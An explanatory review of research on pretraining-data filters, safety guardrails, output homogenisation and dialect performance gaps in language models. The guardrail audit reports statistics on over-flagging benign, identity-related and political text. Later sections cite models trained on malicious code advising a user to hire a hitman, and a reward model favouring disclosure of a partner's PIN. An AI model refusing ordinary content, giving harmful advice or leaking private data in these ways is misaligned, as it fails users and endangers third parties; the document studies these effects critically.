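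Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, identified who had written a page more directly, by collecting 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves. They tested ten filters on other pages from the same sites. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a filter built like GPT-3's would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages. A filter modelled only on Reddit-linked pages put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on most of the quality filters. Individuals' pages scored higher than the more polished pages of organisations, contrary to the researchers' expectations, partly because many organisations' pages are short product listings.

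Some of the geographic gaps came from tools that developers use only to pick out English, so a filter can remove a region's text without anyone having made a judgement about the region. One of these tools, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others contained local names that the tools mistook for foreign text. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

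Deas and colleagues tested their 16 filters on AAE and White-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 favoured the White-aligned pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. The test counted pages as AAE if the dialect classifier gave them a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, readers had found the least real AAE in that range, so the result may reflect how the filters score lyrics and lists of names as much as how they score the dialect.

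Developers have since changed what they count as quality. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu is trained to reproduce a language model's ratings of pages for educational value. DCLM, another popular filter, selects text that resembles instructions and answers. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small model for phones and laptops, lists textbook-style passages written by a language model among its examples of good text.

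Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters to more than 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated a sample of pages into English, scored the translations with the English filters, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Models were then trained on the tenth of pages in each language that best matched English-language standards of quality. These models did about as well as models trained with other multilingual filters, with no loss on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. This is evidence against the fear that such filters remove local facts, although multiple-choice tests would be unlikely to reveal a missing dialect or point of view.

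Quality filters are also a poor substitute for safety filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on mentions of named people in Common Crawl. A quality filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of the sentences that word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. It removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). The C4 word list removed more mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%), partly because "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters flagged.

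Outsiders can run these tests only on filters that developers publish. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, described the filtering of harmful text only in general terms, as a mix of rules and classifiers.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Guardrails check prompts and answers while people use a model. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested filters and guardrails on the same text. They took 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl and picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a region, directly or through a named person whose details are in Wikidata.

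Four filters screened the sentences: the C4 word list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, the toxicity classifier from the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from a research project on safety tests.

The audit measures agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

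where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For example, two people who labelled some of the sentences by hand agreed on 85% of them. They voted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and κ is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46.

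MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (κ = 0.60). Llama-Guard agreed less with either of them (0.34 and 0.30). The C4 word list, which was written for search suggestions, agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard better than Llama-Guard did (0.50 with each). The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the seven systems flagged. Hatebase and HateBERT flagged far fewer.

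| Mentions of | C4 word list | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
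| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Llama-Guard's rate for transgender mentions is 38.1, about 1.8 times its rate of 21.5 for cisgender mentions. The ratio is about 1.6 for the C4 word list and Qwen3Guard and 1.5 for MD-Judge. Mentions of women also had higher rates than mentions of men on all five systems in the table.

Stranisci and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men. The rates for Central America are so close to 100% that many of the sentences may have come from a few sites or templates, perhaps pornographic ones, but the audit does not report their sources.

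### How far the audit's rates can be trusted

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't show how often these systems flag ordinary web text. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged. The earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier covered all the mentions they had sampled, and the C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women, compared with 61.4% for women in the 2026 audit. Both studies found higher rates for women than for men, so the direction of that gap is better supported than its size.

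Selecting sentences in this way can also distort a comparison between groups. The word list, which is mostly sexual, had flagged 76.8% of the transgender mentions but only 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Suppose that Llama-Guard flagged only sentences containing a listed word, and at the same rate for both groups. To flag 21.5% of cisgender mentions, it would have to flag 44% of the sentences containing a listed word, and at that rate it would flag 34% of transgender mentions. Sexual vocabulary could therefore account for up to three-quarters of the gap between the groups. Some of those sentences may be pornography that a developer would reasonably want to remove, and others may be about "sex reassignment", but the two cannot be distinguished from the rates alone.

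The paper's figures are inconsistent. If every sentence in the sample had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 76.9%. The counts of flagged and unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the paper gives 308,308 for the combined set. Either the group rates cover a different sample from the one described or some of the numbers are wrong.

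The audit counts mentions of groups, not text written by their members, so it would count a newspaper report about a transgender athlete but probably miss a transgender woman's blog post about gardening. It also tested filters on single sentences, although developers often use them to remove whole pages. The guardrails judged web sentences as if a user had typed them, so the 38.1% does not measure how often Llama-Guard would block a real conversation about transgender people.

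### What people would have kept

Two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. One of these, flagged as toxic by Dolma, was a medical description of how to examine a wart by scraping off some skin.

These percentages can't be read as the systems' error rates, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Clear-cut cases would probably have produced more agreement with the students. The labels also came from only two students in one research group, who sometimes treated similar sentences differently. They recommended removing some advertisements for sex workers because the advertisements objectified women, and keeping others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

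The skew extends beyond the groups usually described as marginalised to partisan text. All three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners and gain voters, though no filter had. One of the students objected that removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view". Political viewpoints came up in 54 of the written reasons for keeping a sentence, and political slant in 17 of the reasons for removing one. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts were for "politically sensitive" topics. The audit does not break these verdicts down by party, so it cannot show whether the guardrails lean left or right.

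### What happens without filters

Developers have good reasons to filter training text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists safer models, better performance and lower computing costs. Sabolčec and colleagues report that with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, a model can match one trained on unfiltered text while using up to ten times less text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained several times over on a small, strictly filtered set outperform models trained once on a larger, less strictly filtered one.

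According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality classifiers improve a model mainly by removing bad text, not by making the corpus more like the examples of good text. If that is right, a developer might be able to drop spam and broken pages without also favouring the style of Wikipedia.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against filtering. The researchers filtered a random sample of Common Crawl, containing 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in five ways, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best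 on the unfiltered text. Some improved when the researchers added pages with their words shuffled into random order.

Few developers could act on this result yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat filtering at about 10³⁰ calculations, well beyond the largest known training runs. Developers with limited computing power still gain from filtering.

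A study by Longpre and colleagues, which both audits cite, found that removing toxic text from training data made models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it and at some other tasks. Mohri and colleagues cite other work suggesting that toxic behaviour is easier to train out of a model later if the model was trained on toxic text. A developer could therefore keep more of the text that word lists remove and address toxic output at a later stage.

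It is less clear how much this would help the groups whose text filters remove. Mohri and colleagues scored their models mainly on how well they predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written passages. The unfiltered models got better at predicting the kind of text that filters keep, but the experiments don't show whether they also got better at AAE.

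## How training can enlarge a skew in the text

Suppose that, after filtering, 70% of the passages in a corpus that explain a disputed event give explanation A and 30% give explanation B. A model that gave A in 70% of its answers would reproduce this skew without enlarging it. In practice, the more common explanation often makes up a far larger share of a model's answers than of its training text. Some of the extra skew comes from how software uses the model's probabilities to pick words, and some comes from the training that follows pretraining.

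### Next-word training copies proportions

In next-word training, the software penalises the model by −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that the two explanations differ by one word, and that the model gives A's word the probability q and B's word 1 − q. The average penalty over the corpus is then

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.93 at q = 0.95. The penalty is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, so a model that exaggerated the majority explanation would do worse in training than one that matched the corpus.

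Real models only approximate this. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two answers to the same question match. For a 70/30 split, this match rate is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. They proved that the gap between a model's match rate and that of its training text must shrink to zero as the model's probabilities approach those of the text. They then trained four small chat models on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than those of human programmers, and the same kind of training made them less varied.

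### Facts that few pages mention

A model needs enough text on a subject to learn to match it, and many subjects have very little. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents and over 55% with around 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample they read contained enough information to answer the question.

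To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original C4. They also found that five corpora covered much the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts. Adding another web corpus would therefore mostly add text on subjects the first already covered well, which supports Bender and colleagues' argument that more text does not bring diversity.

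Later work, including *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), has also found the link with frequency, but Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts no longer looks right. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model could supply a fact when given the passage leading up to it, then asked about the fact in ordinary questions. By the first test, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to reliably recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first.

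The failures were concentrated in little-read subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. But it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts in the first group, against 85% in the second. Letting it reason first narrowed the recall gap from 21 points to 12.5. The test used only facts from Wikipedia, so it provides little evidence about knowledge that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

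A second account of the same event can be harder to recall than the first. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models gave both accounts for 52% of the questions and only one for nearly all the rest. Models were more likely to recall the fact at all when more documents supported the more common account, and more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the rarer one. These are correlations, and the document counts come from a public corpus, not from each model's training text. Some of the disagreements are probably one source's mistake, so omitting the rarer account can be right.

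How often a name appears in the training text may also distort answers about facts a model has learned. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often in the training text of the open model OLMo 2, while most appear rarely. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (r = 0.62), so a model can often identify the larger of two countries by picking the name that appears more often. A model using that shortcut would probably answer that France is larger than Kazakhstan, although Kazakhstan is about five times the size of France.

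Developers can partly make up for thin coverage by generating more text. *AFCS* (2026) trained models on machine-written passages built around individual facts from Wikipedia. The gains over a simpler rewriting method were largest for little-read subjects.

### How temperature sharpens proportions

When a model answers, software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

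new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 each is squared, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, turns the 70/30 split into about 84/16. As T approaches zero, the probability that the software picks A approaches 1.

The effect is stronger when the alternatives are numerous and individually unlikely. Suppose a model gives Einstein a 40% chance and 60 other physicists 1% each. At T = 0.5, Einstein's share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 60 × 0.0001), or about 96%. All these figures are illustrative. Real answers contain many words, and the software applies the temperature to each in turn, so the effect on a whole explanation depends on where the possible wordings diverge. Users can undo this kind of sharpening if the product lets them raise the temperature.

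### How preference tuning sharpens them further

Preference tuning changes the probabilities themselves. Developers want answers that earn a high reward, meaning a high score from the reward model, but a model that chased the score alone could drift into gibberish that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new, old),

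where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. Written out for each answer y, this is the sum of

new(y) × [reward(y) − β log(new(y)/old(y))].

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That requires reward(y) − β log(new(y)/old(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

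new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β).

Suppose that answers giving explanation A score 0.1 higher than answers giving B, and that β is 0.05 (both figures are again invented). The rule multiplies A's odds by exp(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 2.33 to about 17.2, so a 70/30 split becomes about 95/5. Sampling the tuned model at temperature 0.5 would then square the odds and leave B with about 0.3% of answers. Real training only approximates the rule.

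The rule can also reduce the majority's share. If B scored 0.1 higher than A, the same calculation would turn 70/30 into 24/76, and if the scores were equal, the split would stay at 70/30.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this rule no answer the old model could give ever falls to exactly zero probability, and describes this as preventing collapse onto a few answers. The proof is correct, but someone who asks once is unlikely to see an explanation that has a 0.3% chance of appearing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously treats the reward as the source of the narrowing and the penalty as only opposing it.

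### Typicality bias

It matters, then, whether raters tend to score common answers higher. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, and call the tendency "typicality bias". They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text to be truer. They model the reward as an answer's real merit plus α × log old(y), a bonus for text that the old model already considers likely. Putting this into the tuning rule gives

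new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β).

If A and B have equal merit and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16, the same as at temperature 0.5. Unlike the temperature effect, this sharpening is now part of the model, and it happens even though the raters see no difference in merit.

To test for the bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. Each pair answered the same request, and raters had judged both answers equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more likely under an untuned model, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model. This is good evidence that raters prefer likely text, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the bonus may reward real merit. The estimates also use the average likelihood per word,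 while the tuning rule uses the likelihood of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not give the amount of sharpening in a real model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that tuned models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. Asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure.

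### Models before and after tuning

Comparing a model before and after each stage of training shows which stages reduce the variety of its answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, whose developers release a copy of the model after every stage. They gave each copy prompts from 15 tasks, collected 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

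| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference tuning cut variety in the Instruct version, but both versions lost the most variety earlier, when developers trained the model to imitate example answers. Two other language models had written all the examples for the Think version. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage and regained some variety when its developers trained it on examples from more sources. This fits what Skobelev and colleagues found, since a model that imitates a narrow set of examples well will become narrow too. On a set of prompts about contested values, the finished Think version had lost 78% of its variety.

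Some of this loss of variety was an improvement, because wrong answers add variety too. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

Other work attributes more of the loss of variety to preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the text used after pretraining. The stage that reduces variety most therefore seems to depend on the model and its data.

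The resulting skew can be too large to correct by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the replies gave the same one. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as likely as another. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce odds of a million to one only to a thousand to one.

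### Experiments that change the text

If a model's viewpoint comes from its training text, changing the text should change the viewpoint. Feng and colleagues tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) by training existing models further on partisan text and measuring their positions on social and economic questions. The models picked up the political leaning of the text. That leaning also affected how they classified hate speech against different groups and misinformation from different sources. Feng and colleagues stress that the text need not be toxic to have this effect, so a toxicity filter would not prevent it.

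Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state media text from a training corpus to chatbots. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

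They then trained Llama 2, an open model whose original training included little Chinese, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. A version trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages also described China as autocratic, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democratic country.

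The web pages also made the model's answers more favourable overall, though by less, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. In the experiment, the articles were also concentrated in extra training after the main run, whereas in a real corpus they are mixed with other text. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of any commercial model.

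For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and raters who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 other countries, models tended to be more favourable to a government in the country's own language than in English if the country's press was less free. Both patterns held when the researchers repeated the tests on newer models. Other differences between languages could contribute, but the patterns are what one would expect if controlled media were shaping the training text.

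These results suggest that the dominant viewpoint can differ between languages. The state's view dominates Chinese text about Chinese politics, and a model can absorb it alongside quite different assumptions from English text. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filter out Russian state propaganda for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law suppresses public disagreement on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on them mostly give one side. Filtering can remove some of those pages, but it cannot add the opposing views that people were afraid to write.

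### Is bias built into the design?

In the position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), the linguist Philip Resnik argues that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how these models work. A language model's purpose is to match the probabilities of human text. To do that well, it has to pick up much of what lies behind the text, including its writers' prejudices.

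Resnik gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in the United States: nurses are healthcare workers, they often wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two only happen to be true. Using the second is harmless, but a party guest who met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress, and guessed from their clothes that she was the nurse, would be acting on a stereotype. In next-word training, all three are just patterns in text, and Resnik argues that a model has no way to tell them apart.

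Resnik does not think preference tuning can fix this, because the penalty for moving away from the old model preserves its prejudices along with its useful knowledge. Norms also change faster than developers can collect ratings, and the ratings replace the biases of a vast number of writers with those of a few raters. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. As one example, he cites a study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code. The models also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as when a user who was fed up with her husband was told to hire a hitman.

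Resnik's definition of harmful bias contains a slip. It takes the inverse of the difference between a system's outputs and those it would give without information it ought to ignore, such as a person's race. A system that ignored race completely would show no difference, so the formula would give it infinite harmful bias. Dropping the inverse fixes this, and Resnik says his argument does not depend on the definition.

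The claim about next-word training is largely right, since the penalty −log q does not depend on why a word is common. The claim that the model has no way to tell the three statements apart is less certain. People also write that many nurses are men and that it is rude to guess someone's job from their clothes, and a model that predicts such sentences well has learned something about the norm. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn these distinctions, but he replies that a model's answers cannot settle the question, because a model can avoid a stereotype when asked about it directly and still act on it elsewhere. Tests of dialect prejudice have found this pattern.

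The evidence on later training suggests that skew is not inevitable. Under the tuning rule, a modest reward for the minority explanation reversed a 70/30 split. Skobelev and colleagues brought models' survey answers close to the spread of human answers, and training on a few thousand articles changed Llama 2's answers about China. Researchers have also measured shifts in the opinions expressed by commercial models after tuning. Betley and colleagues found that the effects of narrow training in bad behaviour can spread to other subjects, so the effects of narrow training in good behaviour might spread too.

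These successes do not show that a developer can remove every harmful bias, which is the harder task Resnik has in mind. In each case, someone had chosen a target in advance, such as the answers to a particular survey. A developer who has not noticed that a model neglects explanation B has no reason to reward the model for giving it.

Resnik accepts that the argument assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge, mostly unselected sample of text, and that it might not apply to a model built differently. As a starting point, he suggests designs that separate a word's stable meaning from what tends to accompany it. That might help with the nurse at the party, but it would do less for the two explanations of a disputed event, because neither is part of the meaning of a word.

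## How well models handle non-standard dialects

Language models can give worse answers to questions written in a non-standard dialect than to the same questions in a standard variety. Researchers measure this by giving a model both versions and comparing its scores.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the gap at each stage from raw text to finished answer. The study uses pairs of English texts with the same meaning: tweets in African American English (AAE) that people rewrote in Standard American English (SAE), reasoning questions in both dialects, and passages that a program converted into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.

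Yang checked the tweets and passages with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists x and y is

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The converted passages scored above 0.98 against their originals and the tweets 0.92, while unrelated texts scored about 0.41. The measure also responds to shared wording, since translations of the tweets into other languages scored only 0.53 to 0.87. Still, the scores make it unlikely that the paired texts differ much in meaning. The check did not cover the reasoning questions, which are the ones that show whether dialect speakers get worse answers.

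### Reasoning questions in two dialects

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced a reasoning test called ReDial in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The models they tested got 59.7% right on average in Standard English and 52.9% in AAE. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mostly because its score on the planning questions dropped from 78% to 31%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its overall gap from 11.6 points to 4.3. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 2.6 points lower in AAE than in Standard English.

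Yang tested newer models on a corrected, multiple-choice version of ReDial. The table shows results for the larger model from each family, reasoning step by step. The last column compares the number of wrong answers in the two dialects.

| Model | SAE (% right) | AAE (% right) | Gap (points) | Extra errors in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen 3 | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 57% |
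| Llama 3 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 5% |

The gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 points across all eight models. GPT-5.5 makes so few mistakes in SAE that a three-point gap means someone writing in AAE would get about a third more wrong answers. Because Yang changed the questions, these scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

Some of the gap may come from the rewriting. In one programming question, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which is less precise for any reader. Lin and colleagues had people who don't speak AAE check that each rewrite kept the essential information, but testing whether AAE speakers solve both versions equally well would be a stronger check. Other errors look more like misreadings of the dialect. For example, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement rather than an instruction.

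Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to fully explain why models do worse on African American English (AAE). Lin and colleagues added typos to the Standard English questions until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the AAE version. The larger models still did better on the questions with typos than on the AAE ones. They also did better when a program added AAE grammar to the questions than when AAE speakers rewrote them, so tests that rely on automatic conversion probably underestimate the drop in performance.

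### How text is split into tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build the tokenizer from a large sample of text. In the most common method, the software starts with very small units, such as single letters, and repeatedly merges the pair that most often appears side by side. A frequent word like "building" usually ends up as one token, but a rarer spelling like "buildin'" may stay in pieces. A tokenizer might split the same sentence in SAE and AAE like this:

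She | is | building | a | house

She | build | in | ' | a | house

The AAE sentence has one word fewer but one token more, so it takes 1.5 tokens per word instead of 1.

The difference is much smaller in real text. Yang tested seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-5, and found that the AAE tweets took 0.07 more tokens per word on average. Companies often charge by the token, so AAE speakers would pay slightly more for the same message.

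Among the converted passages, Appalachian, AAE and Chicano English took more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yang notes that this order loosely follows the incomes of the dialects' speakers, but with only five dialects the match could easily be a coincidence. Using fewer tokens does not guarantee better answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports some of the largest accuracy drops for Singaporean English and AAE. On questions from a general knowledge test that models had answered correctly in SAE, accuracy in these two dialects was 7 to 20 points lower. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out questions that a model got right only in the dialect.

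To separate the tokenizer's effect from the model's, Yang gave nine small models the ReDial questions in both dialects, split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. How the tokenizer splits the question therefore doesn't explain the gap. Tokenization could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way.

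### What happens inside the model

Yang measured next-token loss (−log q, where q is the probability assigned to the correct token) on ReDial for nine pretrained-only models. The loss was 0.56 higher per token in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English, so the models typically gave the correct token in AAE only about 57% (e^−0.56) of the probability they gave the correct token in Standard American English. This gap is to be expected, given how little AAE survives in training corpora.

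Yang also computed a gradient for each text, which describes how training on that text would change the model's internal numbers. If a model learned the same thing from the AAE and SAE versions of a question, their gradients should be similar. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated questions in SAE. Yang concludes that AAE text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

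The similarity scores don't quite support that conclusion, because the measure depends heavily on spelling. Deleting 15% of the letters from an SAE question gave a similarity of 0.36, and alternating capital and small letters gave 0.29. Unfamiliar grammar should also change the gradient, because the model has to learn the grammar as well as the content. Yang did not train any models, so the study shows differences between the dialects at each stage but not how much each stage adds to the gap in accuracy.

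When a model answered a question, a simple classifier could still identify the question's dialect from the model's internal state more than 99% of the time. Yet by Yang's measure, the AAE questions were closer to the SAE originals in the model's internal representations than the misspelled or translated versions were. Accuracy still fell by 3.1 points in AAE, compared with at most 1.2 points for the misspelled and translated questions. This is the study's best evidence that a model can represent two texts as similar and still answer one of them worse.

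### What reward models prefer

Reward models, which score answers during preference tuning, can also handle dialects unevenly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model was right if it scored the better answer higher. When software converted the prompts and answers into AAE, accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model preferred a refusal to the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

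All 17 reward models also scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in African American English (AAE), even when the prompt was in AAE. Tuning a model toward higher-scoring replies would therefore steer it toward answering AAE speakers in mainstream English.

Some of the reward models' preference for mainstream English may be a preference for text that software has not altered, rather than a reaction to African American English (AAE) itself. In an earlier test, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of text from part of the AAE conversion software at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine reward models preferred the AAE version, six preferred the mainstream version and two had no clear preference. This test was also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets and the reward models scored them without a prompt.

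Yang's results for ten reward models are mixed too. Each scored the same correct answer to a ReDial question in SAE and in AAE. Eight had a small but statistically significant preference for one dialect, and its direction depended on the subject. On average, they favoured SAE for programming and AAE for logic and planning. Yang also had the models score single words as answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", tended to score higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "calculate". These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of either.

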